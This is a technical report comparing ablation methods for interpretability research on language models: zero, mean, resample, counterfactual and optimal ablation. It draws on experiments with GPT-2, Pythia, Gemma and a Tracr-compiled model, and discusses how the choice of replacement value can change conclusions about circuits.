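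The mean is therefore a reasonable default for components that feed almost directly into the output, such as the name movers, but a weaker one for early components whose outputs pass through many layers.

### A compiled model whose algorithm is known

Miller and colleagues show what effect the constant part can have in a model whose workings are known. They use Tracr, a program that compiles a written algorithm into transformer weights without training. The model reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

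The algorithm uses only one MLP block and one attention head. The head receives the MLP block's output and has a direct connection from the input. The input encodes each letter's identity and its position in the string, but the head uses only the position from this connection. The third position has the same encoding in every string, so μ contains everything the head uses from the connection, and δ(x) contains only letter identities, which the head does not use.

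Zeroing the connection destroys the position information, and the connection looks essential. Miller and colleagues contrast this with inserting the connection's value from another string, which changes nothing because the positions are identical. A separate mean for each position would also change nothing, for the same reason, so the connection looks irrelevant. (A single mean for all positions would blur the encodings and do damage again.)

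Both results are correct because the two ablations test different things. The model needs the connection to produce the behaviour from scratch, as zero ablation shows, but mean ablation shows that it can tell these inputs apart without it.

The difference had already caused confusion in an earlier benchmark, which defined the correct circuit for this model by what zero ablation would require. The benchmark then used that circuit to grade three automatic search methods that insert values from other strings or approximate doing so, and all three appeared to miss part of it. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match the kind of ablation the methods used, and also made two of the methods ablate connections instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

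They apply the same distinction to IOI. They think researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if they take that behavior for granted and want to know what determines which name it outputs.

The second half of this advice is sound when the mean is over prompts that all call for a name. The first half suits a compiled model better than a trained one. In the Tracr model, the constant that zero ablation removes is part of the algorithm. In GPT-2, the constant also includes value biases and anything else the head adds on every text. Replacing the head's output with its mean over ordinary text would keep those general constants and remove most of what is specific to sentences that call for a name, so it seems a better test of how the model decides to output one.

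### How much the choice matters in trained models

Zero and mean ablation differ most when an experimenter ablates many components at once on a narrow task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses ablation to shrink GPT-2 small. Permanently zeroing a component is equivalent to deleting it, and permanently mean-ablating it is equivalent to replacing it with a bias, so both save parameters. The method works from the last layer to the first, ablating each component in turn and keeping the ablation if the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a set threshold.

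One task was to supply the third letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". When outputs were replaced with zeros, at most about 20% of the parameters (not counting the embedding matrices) could be removed before accuracy collapsed. With means, a model that kept all the MLP blocks and only 2 of the 144 heads still got every test prompt right. The means that replaced the other 142 heads' outputs came from acronym prompts, so they may well include the information that a capital letter comes next.

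The gap nearly disappears on general data. Pochinkov and colleagues ablated a random half of the attention neurons in three language models and one image classifier, and computed the means from broad datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct top predictions.

| Model | Intact | Half zeroed | Half set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55 | 42 | 42 |
| Mistral 7B | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73 | 49 | 51 |
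| ViT Base (images) | 80 | 49 | 49 |

When Pochinkov and colleagues ablated 90% of the neurons, zero ablation did slightly better than mean ablation in RoBERTa and the image model. These results fit the split into μ and δ(x). Over varied text, most neurons average close to zero, so the two replacements are almost the same. Over acronym prompts, a neuron's average includes everything those prompts have in common, which may be a lot. The two studies also chose what to ablate differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reference distribution.

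The choice between zero and mean ablation can reverse a conclusion about a single head. A small experiment in May 2026 used Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing one head in the same layer cut the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that the head increases it, but mean ablation of that head raised the activity by 7%. Ablating another head, however, reduced a different feature's activity by about 30% under both methods.

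The experiment covered one layer of one model, and its effect sizes may not hold elsewhere. The mean ablation also does not prove that the head is irrelevant. The mean came from prompts that all contained a repetition, so it may have kept part of the signal being tested, like the mean over IOI prompts in the table above. A mean over text without repetitions would be a better test.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, did take their mean from prompts that lack the behaviour under study. They gave Gemma-2 9B sums with answers that were too high by one, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and then asked for 3+3. After 16 such examples the model continued the pattern and answered 7, or its equivalent, 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues traced this to six attention heads that appear to add the extra one. They ablated these heads in three ways:

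- with zeros
- with the mean over 100 prompts of ordinary addition
- with the heads' outputs on a paired prompt in which the sums were correct

In all three cases the model stopped adding one and solved every sum correctly. Ablating six random heads with values from the paired prompts had little effect. These results are strong evidence that the six heads matter, because general damage would be unlikely to leave the model's arithmetic perfect.

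The agreement between methods is only weakly informative because accuracy had reached 0% on one measure and 100% on the other, so it could not show whether one replacement had a larger effect than another. The choice of reference distribution probably mattered too. If the mean had come from prompts with the off-by-one pattern, the instruction to add one would have been constant across them, and mean ablation might have left much of the behaviour intact.

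Some tasks offer no good reference distribution. Park and colleagues studied heads that become active when developers train a model to reason at length, and they chose zero ablation because mean ablation barely separated their groups of heads. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, they replaced the outputs of five heads that had emerged in this training with their means, and then did the same for five heads specific to the model before training. Both replacements lowered the score on a set of competition mathematics problems from about 60 to about 50. They attribute the similar drops to prompts that vary in length, meaning and stage of reasoning. A mean for each position would suffer from this variation because the 3,000th token of one solution has little in common with the 3,000th token of another.

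That is a fair reason to distrust the mean in this setting, but it does not make zero more accurate. If the two groups matter equally, a good method should fail to separate them. On the same problems, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, and zeroing the older heads lowered it to 53.0, so zero ablation did separate the groups, but it ranked the older heads as more important. Zeroing a third group, heads that the model uses for trivia questions, reduced every score to zero, including those on mathematics. This could mean that these heads do something essential to all text, or that the later layers cannot cope without the constant part of their output. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the score on one mathematics competition from 40.0 to 53.3. Park and colleagues interpret a large loss only as evidence that the model needs the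 heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

Comparing heads with one another can partly compensate for the weaknesses of zero ablation. Huang chose the five heads whose removal hurt most on one half of the word-copying prompts, then measured their effect on the other half. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers, and none of 1,000 draws of either kind matched the chosen five. The general harm of zeroing a head therefore doesn't fully explain the result.

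The 0.412-nat effect could still come from zeroing heads with a large or widely used constant part. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where a change affects nearly everything that follows. Huang also tested whether zeroing the five heads hurt copying more than an unrelated task, simple addition. GPT-2 small never gets these sums right, so Huang measured the log-probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. Zeroing the chosen heads hurt copying more by 0.139 nats, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference. With more prompts, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and 27% of random sets matched it. In DistilGPT2, zeroing the chosen heads affected copying much more than addition, and no random set matched them. Huang did not run mean ablation, which would have shown how much of the 0.412 nats depends on the heads' constant part.

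## Resample and counterfactual ablation: inserting the value from another input

Zero and mean ablation insert the same value on every prompt. Resample and counterfactual ablation instead insert the component's output from a run on another prompt, so later layers receive a value that the component actually produces. That value carries evidence about the other prompt, so what the experiment measures depends on how the two prompts differ.

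### Two procedures under one name

In resample ablation, the experimenter draws the other prompt from the task without regard to the current one. Li and Janson do this on IOI in four steps:

1. Draw a second prompt at random.
2. If it is longer than the current prompt, use only its first tokens. If it is shorter, add padding tokens at its start until the lengths match.
3. Run the model on the second prompt and store component A's output at every token position.
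4. Run the model on the current prompt, replacing A's output at each position with the stored output from the same position.

Counterfactual ablation replaces step 1 with a rule that builds a partner for each prompt, for example by changing the names in it. The partner normally has the same length as the prompt, so step 2 is unnecessary. Resample ablation computes M_A(x, A(x')), where x' is independent of x. Counterfactual ablation computes M_A(x, A(π(x))), where π is the pairing rule.

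Many papers call both procedures resample ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda also treat activation patching, interchange intervention and causal tracing as names for the same technique. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses "resampling ablations" for ablations that insert values from counterfactual inputs. A reader can usually tell which procedure a paper used by checking whether the other prompt reveals anything about the current one, as it does in counterfactual ablation.

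### Why the tokens have to line up

As in the earlier example of the prompt about lunch, a value from a prompt with different words in the same places contradicts the information in the remaining components, even when those words are irrelevant to the task. The size of this effect depends on how varied the task's prompts are.

Li and Janson compare IOI with the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a number above 89. All Greater-Than prompts share one template, so a random second prompt, such as "The deal began in 1547 and ended in 15", differs only in the noun and the years. IOI has many templates, so a prompt about friends finding a bone at the store may get its replacement value from one about a long argument, and few positions match.

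Li and Janson searched for good circuits on each task, ablated everything outside them, and ran random circuits for comparison. The table gives the losses in nats.

| Replacement | IOI, selected circuit | IOI, random circuits | Greater-Than, selected circuit | Greater-Than, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 1.779 | 6.527 | 0.056 | 2.109 |
| Counterfactual | 0.191 | 4.264 | 0.021 | 1.785 |

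On IOI, the selected circuit's loss is about nine times as large under resampling as under counterfactual ablation. On Greater-Than, it is less than three times as large. The generally larger losses on IOI don't explain this gap, because under resampling the selected circuit's loss is 27% of a random circuit's on IOI and only 3% on Greater-Than. The search ran separately for each kind of ablation, so the rows describe different circuits. Even so, misaligned tokens are a convincing explanation for the gap, and Li and Janson favour it.

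The same effect is milder for single components. Across GPT-2 small's heads and MLP blocks, the average loss on IOI is 0.0559 under resample ablation, nearly twice the 0.0296 under counterfactual ablation.

For some questions, no second input aligns well with the first. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so the position of "city" receives an output computed at "a". Swapping the two steps in "Make a left turn, then walk forward one block" changes the token at many positions. Li and Janson expect this problem to grow as researchers move from template sentences to ordinary text, where nobody has designed a second input for each passage.

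### Neutral and opposed partners

Aligned partner inputs can still differ greatly in how they affect the answer. A neutral partner favours none of the answers under study, while an opposed partner is one whose correct answer is the wrong answer for the original input.

Suppose that, on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", one head adds 2 to the logit of the name it copies, here John, and the rest of the model puts John's logit 1 above Mary's. The full logit difference is then 3.

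- A neutral partner uses fresh names: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave the apple to". The head now adds 2 to Bob, and the difference between John and Mary falls to 1.
- An opposed partner changes only the last name: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to". The head now adds 2 to Mary, and the difference falls to −1.

Removing the head's contribution would also leave a difference of 1, so by this measure the neutral partner approximates deletion, while the opposed partner doubles the apparent effect. KL divergence would still reflect some spoofing with the neutral partner, because Bob's logit has risen by 2 and the prompt never mentions Bob. Partners with three different names don't point to one correct answer, though a head may still copy one of the three.

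For the Greater-Than task, Li and Janson follow earlier work and change the first year to end in 01, which makes almost every two-digit ending valid. All prompts get the same new ending, so the replacement carries no information about the original ending.

This partner comes close to deletion but still misleads the model somewhat. In a simplified example, a model spreads its probability evenly over all later years in the century, every starting year is equally common, and a single component carries the starting year. If we treat years as continuous, always inserting the start of the century increases the loss by exactly 1 nat on average. The split derived earlier assigns 0.58 nats to deletion and 0.42 to spoofing. Without the starting year, the best guess favours late years, because 99 comes after nearly every possible starting year and 02 after almost none. The spoofing arises because the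 inserted value makes the model give all years the same probability instead.

Counterfactual inputs with the opposite answer suit experiments that are meant to change the model's answer. Mueller and colleagues describe the counterfactuals in their circuit tests as pushing the model towards the opposite answer, and they count a circuit as successful if inserting the counterfactual values outside it has little effect. Their scores therefore measure how well the circuit preserves the answer against contrary evidence, which is a harder requirement than preserving it when evidence is missing.

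### Choosing which words to change

Inserting a value from another prompt can only reveal information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Inserting values from an Italian translation locates components that carry the prompt's language, while inserting values from "The Louvre is in" locates components that carry the landmark. A component that signals only that the answer is a place would have the same output on both landmark prompts, so swapping that output would have no effect, however much the model relies on it.

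They also list changes to an IOI sentence and the property each one traces. The table below applies the idea to the running example, where the names appear in the order Mary, John, Mary and the answer is John.

| Names in the partner | Its answer | What differs from the current prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob | The names themselves |
| John, Mary, John | Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
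| John, Mary, Mary | John | The position of the answer, but not the name |
| Mary, John, John | Mary | Both the name and its position |
| Mary, John, Anna | None | Whether any name repeats |

Suppose a head signals that the answer is the second name mentioned, without carrying the name itself. Its output on "John, Mary, John" is the same as on the original input, so substituting that output has no effect and makes the head look irrelevant. On "Mary, John, John", the head signals the first name instead, and substituting that output may switch the model's answer to Mary. A researcher who ran only the second test could easily mistake this head for one that carries names. Running both tests, or adding "John, Mary, Mary", would correct the mistake.

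Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when searching for components, because each result then concerns one property. To check a finished account of a circuit, they recommend changing everything the account says matters.

### What a changed answer establishes

If inserting a component's value from the partner prompt makes the model give the partner prompt's answer, then the component's output differs between the prompts in a way that bears on the answer, and later layers respond to that difference. This specific change is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because general damage would rarely produce the partner prompt's answer.

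The most informative experiments predict an answer that is correct for neither prompt. Mueller and colleagues give an example from addition. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 as children learn to: 7 + 5 = 12, write 2 and carry 1, then 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, giving 42. In 30 + 47 there is nothing to carry, and the answer is 77. Now run the model on 17 + 25 but insert, from the run on 30 + 47, only the part of its internal state that supposedly holds the carried digit. The possible results have different meanings:

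- 32 means that the inserted part carried "nothing to carry" and the model used it: 1 + 2 + 0 = 3.
- 77 suggests that the part carried the whole answer.
- 42 means that the part made no difference to the answer on this pair.
- Any other number suggests damage, or an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

This is an interchange intervention. The researcher makes the same swap in a hypothetical algorithm and in the network, and counts how often the two give the same answer. The swap is meant to spoof the network by giving it evidence for another input. Zero or mean ablation might also lower the probability of 42, but neither is designed to produce 32.

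The same experiment is a poor measure of how much the model loses without the carried digit. Suppose the digit is missing but the model still has the information that the answer ends in 2. Of the ten pairs of digits whose sum ends in 2, seven add up to 12 and three add up to 2, so a well-calibrated model would give 42 a probability of 0.7 and 32 a probability of 0.3. If the full model was certain of 42, the loss due to missing information is 0.36 nats. If the inserted value leaves 42 with a probability of 0.01, the measured loss is 4.6 nats, nearly 13 times as much.

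The addition hypothesis did only moderately well. Mueller and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains on examples to find the directions in the residual stream that best fit a hypothesis. At the best layer, the network's answer matched the algorithm's in 65% of swaps for Llama-3.1 8B and 35% for Gemma-2 2B. Either these models do not carry digits the way people are taught to, or the search did not find the right directions.

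Multiple-choice questions gave clearer results. The hypothesis was that the model first works out the position of the right option and then fetches its letter. Suppose the current prompt labels its options A to D and the last option, D, is right, while the partner prompt labels its options P to S and the second option, Q, is right. If the inserted value carries a position, the model should answer B, the second letter in the current prompt. If it carries a letter, the model should answer Q. These predictions can separate the two stages, which a comparison of total losses could not do. On a set of school science questions, at the best layers for each prediction, the model's answers matched the position prediction in 84% to 88% of swaps and the letter prediction in 94% to 99%.

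An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one, because other components may carry the same information and outweigh the inserted value.

### Patching in both directions

The experiments so far insert a component's value from a "corrupted" prompt into a "clean" run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. In the reverse, called denoising, the experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt, inserts the component's clean value, and checks whether the original answer returns. Roughly, noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether restoring it is sufficient.

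The two can disagree completely. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine components A and B that both feed a third, C. In one version, C works only if both inputs are clean (A AND B). In the other, one clean input is enough (A OR B).

| Experiment on A alone | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Noising: corrupted A in a clean run | Behaviour breaks | Behaviour survives |
| Denoising: clean A in a corrupted run | Behaviour stays broken | Behaviour returns |

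In the AND version, denoising A doesn't restore the output because B is still corrupted, so only noising reveals that A matters. Only denoising reveals this in the OR version, because the clean B preserves the output when A is noised. Transformers contain both arrangements, since a head and the earlier head it depends on resemble an AND, while two heads that do the same job resemble an OR.

The logic treats a corrupted value as an input that has been switched off. But if the value comes from an input that supports the opposite answer, it may count against the original one. In the earlier example, any of the three redundant components could have supported the answer alone, as in an OR, yet noising just one with a value from the other input reversed the decision.

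Denoising can also mislead, because a late component's clean value already includes the results of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, while restoring the head alone does not. A researcher who only denoised might conclude that the neuron completes the phrase by itself, whereas noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

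When the two inputs have opposite answers, general damage also looks like partial recovery. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, score denoising on a scale where the corrupted run's logit difference counts as 0 and the clean run's counts as 1. Suppose these differences are −3.56 and +3.56. A patch that only removes the model's preference between the names gives a difference of 0 and so scores 0.5, as if it had restored half of the behaviour. Checking each answer's score separately, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise, helps to expose the mistake.

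### Real values or constants?

The main argument for taking replacements from other inputs, as Mueller and colleagues summarise it, is that the component only receives values it would actually produce. Zeros and means may lie far from any such value. The argument is strong for a single component, but a real value can still be unnatural in combination with the rest of the network.

Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, uses resampling as a strict test of a researcher's account of what each connection in a circuit carries. It replaces each connection's value with one from another input that matches the original in what the connection is said to carry but may differ in everything else. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, the path through the head should carry only the first word, so its value can come from "Nobel" followed by a random word. The neuron's direct input should carry only the second word,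 so its value can come from a random word followed by "Peace". The account passes the test if the model still predicts "Prize".

Spoofing makes this test stricter. If the path through the head also carried information about the second word, the replacement would supply false evidence about that word and probably make the prediction worse. A constant could not be used instead, because it would erase the information that is essential according to the account.

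Resample ablation overstates a component's importance because each draw pushes the model towards a particular wrong output, which adds to the measured loss. Using more draws per prompt makes the estimate less noisy but does not remove this bias, since each draw is scored separately.

Averaging the predictions from random draws before scoring them lowers the loss. In the two-input classifier, the loss falls from 2.25 nats to 0.64, the same as for a model that hedges. In the model with probability sigmoid(10A − 2), it falls from 2.20 nats to 0.50, which is exactly the part due to deletion. The loss falls because the average prediction over all draws is the best uninformed prediction when nothing else carries information.

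When other components do carry information, the average prediction may not be the best available, but its loss never exceeds the average of the individual runs' losses. Averaging requires many runs for each prompt, and the result may not match the behavior of any single ablated model.

### Gaussian noise and token replacement

Before paired prompts became the usual choice, some researchers corrupted a prompt by adding random numbers to the vectors of its key words. This was convenient because nobody had to write a second prompt. An influential 2022 study of factual recall corrupted the subject of a sentence this way, then restored clean values to find where the model retrieves the fact.

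Zhang and Nanda compared this Gaussian noise with replacing the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts on the larger GPT-2 XL and restored the outputs of a window of five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was hardly noticeable with replaced words. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, though, word replacement gave the sharper pattern.

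One experiment on IOI compared two ways of corrupting the second mention of the repeated name: adding noise and changing it to the other name. The two methods identified different sets of heads. With logit difference as the metric, both detected only one of the three name movers, so restoring one head at a time is a limited test with either corruption.

The behavior of head 0.10 suggests that noise disrupts the model's ordinary workings. This head normally attends from the second mention of a name to the first, which helps with the task by signaling the repetition. Under noise, it appeared to harm performance, and Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. When names were replaced instead, the name movers attended as they do on an ordinary prompt, but with the roles of the two names swapped.

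In Li and Janson's terms, word replacement supplies evidence for another input, whereas noise can create a state that no input produces. Noise is also hard to adjust, since Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model can still recover the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than in the original study. They reported in 2024 that noise was no longer often used.

### A small effect that depended on the replacement

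*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) illustrates how an inserted value can affect a conclusion about circuits. The researchers asked whether language models use different circuits for common and rare words. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. Each prompt contained five words, a target, ten distracting words, and the first five words again, all from the same frequency band. The correct next word was the target.

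To find circuits, they replaced values on individual connections with values from a partner input, in which random words from the same band replaced the five repeated words. They call this resample ablation, but in this report's terms it is counterfactual ablation. The circuits they found differed noticeably between bands.

They then added the connections found for only one band to a core shared by all the circuits. If these connections were specialised, they should raise accuracy more on their own band than on others. The table gives the difference between the two gains, where 0.01 is one percentage point of accuracy.

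| Model | Paired prompt | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.016 | −0.001 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.069 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.048 |

With paired prompts, every model showed a small, statistically significant advantage for the band on which the connections were found. The advantage nearly disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant in any model under mean ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that it probably came from the replacement values rather than from specialised computation.

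That explanation is plausible because the search kept connections that helped the circuit withstand interference from random words of a given band, and the test then applied interference from the same band. This alone could make a connection help slightly more on the band used to select it than on other bands.

The evidence that the advantage "disappeared" is mixed. Zero ablation reduced accuracy in the three larger models to below 0.4%, which left almost no room for a difference to appear. Pythia-160M is the most useful case because the added connections still raised its accuracy by 12.7 percentage points under zero ablation, equally on all bands. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in the three larger models was two to four times as large as with paired prompts. It was not statistically significant, but this does not show that it was zero. The shared core's accuracy in those models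 was also at most 0.5%, so the gains started from almost nothing.

Bayat Makou and colleagues apply the same caution to their second task, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are". Only Pythia-410M showed a significant advantage with paired prompts, of 0.019, and it fell to 0.002 under zero ablation. When they compared the ablation methods directly, no difference survived correction for multiple tests. They point out that significance under one method but not another does not prove the methods disagree.

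The broader finding, that different-looking circuits mostly performed the same function, does not depend on the small advantage. With paired prompts, connections found for one band gave other bands 81% to 97% of the benefit they gave their own. Under mean ablation, the range was 66% to 96%.

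## Optimal ablation: choosing the constant that does least harm

Zeros, means and values from other prompts all follow a rule that ignores how the later layers will respond. Optimal ablation uses that response to choose the replacement, by searching for the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the originals. Li and Janson, who proposed the method, call this constant a*:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over inputs x of KL( M(x) ‖ M_A(x, a) )

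The average runs over the whole task, so a* is the same for every prompt. The optimal gap is the ablation loss gap when A is set to a*.

### The question behind the definition

Li and Janson began by asking how well the model could have done on the task, at best, without the component. In their definition, they turn each part of this question into a condition.

- The ablation loss gap measures performance.
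- The model stays as it is. Only A's output changes, and all the weights remain the same.
- "Without the component" means a total ablation.
- "Best" means the smallest loss that any total ablation achieves.

Optimal ablation keeps the model fixed, whereas much of the statistical work on variable importance measures how well any predictor could do without a given variable. A transformer retrained without one head might learn to perform that head's function elsewhere, so its loss would reveal little about the original model.

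The last condition is the most open to dispute. It depends on the earlier argument that deletion cannot explain a difference in loss between two total ablations of A.

### Why no total ablation has a smaller gap

Let g(a) be the average loss when the experimenter sets A to a on every input. The proof takes four steps:

1. Any total ablation draws its replacement from some distribution. For zero and mean ablation, the draw always gives the same value.
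2. The draw is independent of the input. The average loss over all runs that happen to draw a is therefore g(a).
3. The gap for the whole procedure is the average of g(a) over the draws.
4. By definition, g(a*) is no larger than g(a) for any a, so it is no larger than an average of such values.

In the earlier model with probability sigmoid(10A − 2), g(0) is 1.06 and g(1) is 3.34. Resampling gives their average, 2.20, while the best constant gives 0.50.

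The proof works for any loss function and any component, from one neuron to a set of heads. It also shows that a random replacement has no advantage over a well-chosen constant. The proof fails at step 2 for counterfactual ablation, because the inserted value depends on the current prompt. A partner prompt may preserve useful information, so the counterfactual gap can be smaller than the optimal ablation gap.

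### Finding the constant

No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson train it by gradient descent. They start at the task mean and freeze the model's weights. They run the ablated model on a small batch of prompts, adjust the constant slightly in the direction that reduces the KL divergence, and repeat.

This search may stop before it reaches the true minimum. The measured gap is then too large, and the component looks more important than the definition implies. The proof covers only a*, so it may not hold for the value that training finds.

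For single components, Li and Janson train a separate constant for each token position and pool the later positions, as they do for means. They leave the padding token's position unablated. For circuits, they use one constant per component for all positions after the padding token. They initialize it to a mean that excludes the early positions, where the model's encoding of position may have unusual effects. A shared constant is less flexible, so its smallest possible gap cannot be lower than with separate constants, but it suits ordinary text, where the twelfth token of one passage has no particular relation to the twelfth token of another.

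For an attention head, the constant replaces the 64 numbers that the head produces before the output projection. If Li and Janson had instead trained 768 numbers after the projection, the constant could have changed the residual stream in directions that the head can never affect. Training one constant for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small means training 18,432 numbers.

Some earlier methods similarly scale a block's output down to zero and leave a trained bias in its place, but they do this to shrink the network, not to measure what the block contributed.

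### Six replacements compared on IOI

Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, one at a time, with six kinds of replacement. The third column of the table gives the gap under optimal ablation as a percentage of the gap under that row's method, for the median component. The last column compares each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same.

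| Replacement | Average gap (nats) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

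For the median component, zeroing does about nine times as much damage as the trained constant, and using the mean does about three times as much. The means over the two reference distributions give almost the same results here.

The median and average figures for counterfactual ablation differ so much because a minority of components causes most of the excess over the optimal gap. Summed over all 156 components, the counterfactual gaps come to about 4.6 nats and the optimal gaps to about 0.5, an excess of 4.1. In at least half of the components, the counterfactual gap exceeds the optimal one by no more than an eighth, so together they account for at most an eighth of 0.5 nats, or about 0.07. At least 98% of the excess comes from the rest, and possibly from only a few components.

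Li and Janson's claim that spoofing causes most of the loss under counterfactual ablation therefore fits the total, but not a typical component. For a typical component, a well-chosen partner prompt gives nearly the same result as a trained constant. The summary figures do not show which components are exceptions.

Li and Janson regard counterfactual ablation as the best earlier measure of deletion, so they count its rank correlation of 0.907 with optimal ablation as support for their method. Because the two methods choose their replacements so differently, the agreement suggests that training the constants did not disrupt the ranking. It is weaker evidence that optimal ablation isolates deletion, because Li and Janson attribute most of counterfactual ablation's total loss to spoofing.

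### Tracing where a model recalls facts

Li and Janson repeated the 2022 study's experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, but hid the subject of each prompt with a trained constant instead of noise. They then restored the clean outputs of one or more neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned. In their slides, they label the constant "generic country" in an example about capital cities.

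The recovered effect is

1 − (shortfall after restoring the component) / (shortfall with the subject hidden)

where the shortfall is how far the right answer's probability lies below its value in the full model, averaged over prompts. Li and Janson used only prompts that the model completes correctly, trained the constant on 60% of them and tested it on the rest. On the test prompts, the right answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the full model, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. Noise is a partial ablation, so some information about the subject probably remained.

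| Restored outputs | Recovered effect, noise | Recovered effect, constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best five attention layers, last token | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Five attention layers centred on layers 15 to 23, last token (average) | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Five MLP blocks, all subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| Five MLP blocks, last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

With the constant, the peak was at attention layers 30 to 34. Layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% on their own, whereas the 2022 study focused on groups of layers because single layers had little effect under noise.

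Some of the higher peak comes from the method itself, because Li and Janson train the constant to minimise the shortfall that remains after they restore the component, which tends to raise the recovered effect. But they trained the constant the same way for the middle attention layers, where the recovered effect was close to zero. The contrast between layers is therefore better evidence of precise localisation than the height of the peak.

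The MLP results also weaken the 2022 study's claim that the subject's last token is a uniquely important site for recalling facts. With noise, restoring the MLP outputs at that token alone recovers 57% as much as restoring them at all subject tokens, but this falls to 32% with the constant. The earlier subject tokens may therefore matter more than the study suggested. Li and Janson leave open whether finding these sites helps with practical tasks such as editing a fact in a model.

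A related experiment supports the idea that the late attention layers matter at the last token. Li and Janson replaced the outputs of all attention layers after a given layer with trained constants at the last position, so that no more information could reach it from earlier tokens, but left the MLP blocks running. In GPT-2 XL, the loss was below 0.01 from about layer 35 onwards, so the last position already held almost all the information needed from the rest of the text. The tuned lens, which fits a linear map to predict the final state from an intermediate one, did not reach that accuracy at any layer.

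### Is the excess entirely spoofing?

Li and Janson conclude that when another total ablation has a larger gap than the optimal constant, spoofing causes the excess "entirely". This follows if a component's importance is the smallest loss achievable without it and spoofing covers all loss above that minimum. The conclusion can be false if spoofing has a narrower meaning.

In an invented model, component A outputs two numbers. The first, A₁, is +1 when the right answer is yes and −1 when it is no. The second, A₂, is 0 on every prompt in the task. Component B always has the same value as A₁. The logit difference between yes and no is

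4.6 × A₁ + 4.6 × A₂ × B

Since A₂ is always 0, the full model ignores B and uses A₁ to give the right answer a probability of 0.99. Suppose that both answers are equally common and an experimenter now ablates A:

| Replacement for A | Response of the model | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean: (0, 0) | Gives each answer a probability of 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Resample: (+1, 0) or (−1, 0) | Is confident, and wrong half the time | 2.25 |
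| Optimal: (0, 1) | Uses B and answers as before | 0 |

The optimal gap is zero, so by this measure A is unimportant and the mean's 0.64 nats are entirely due to spoofing. But the mean supplies no evidence for either answer, and the model spreads its probability across both, as it should when evidence is missing. The optimal constant does better only because it activates a connection to B that the full model never uses on this task.

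Zero is the correct answer to Li and Janson's question, because this model could have done just as well without A. But it is misleading about how the model works, since every answer depended on A.

Spoofing in the broad sense also includes the harm zero ablation does by removing a head's constant part, even though that removal gives no evidence of another input. A gap much larger than the optimal one is therefore not enough to show that the model mistook one prompt for another.

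Li and Janson acknowledge that they have no fully precise definition of importance and that there may be no rigorous way to prove one measure correct. They defend optimal ablation partly by its usefulness in applications. This is more modest than their statement that optimal ablation gives the unique answer to their question, but the two positions are compatible if they could reasonably have chosen a different question.

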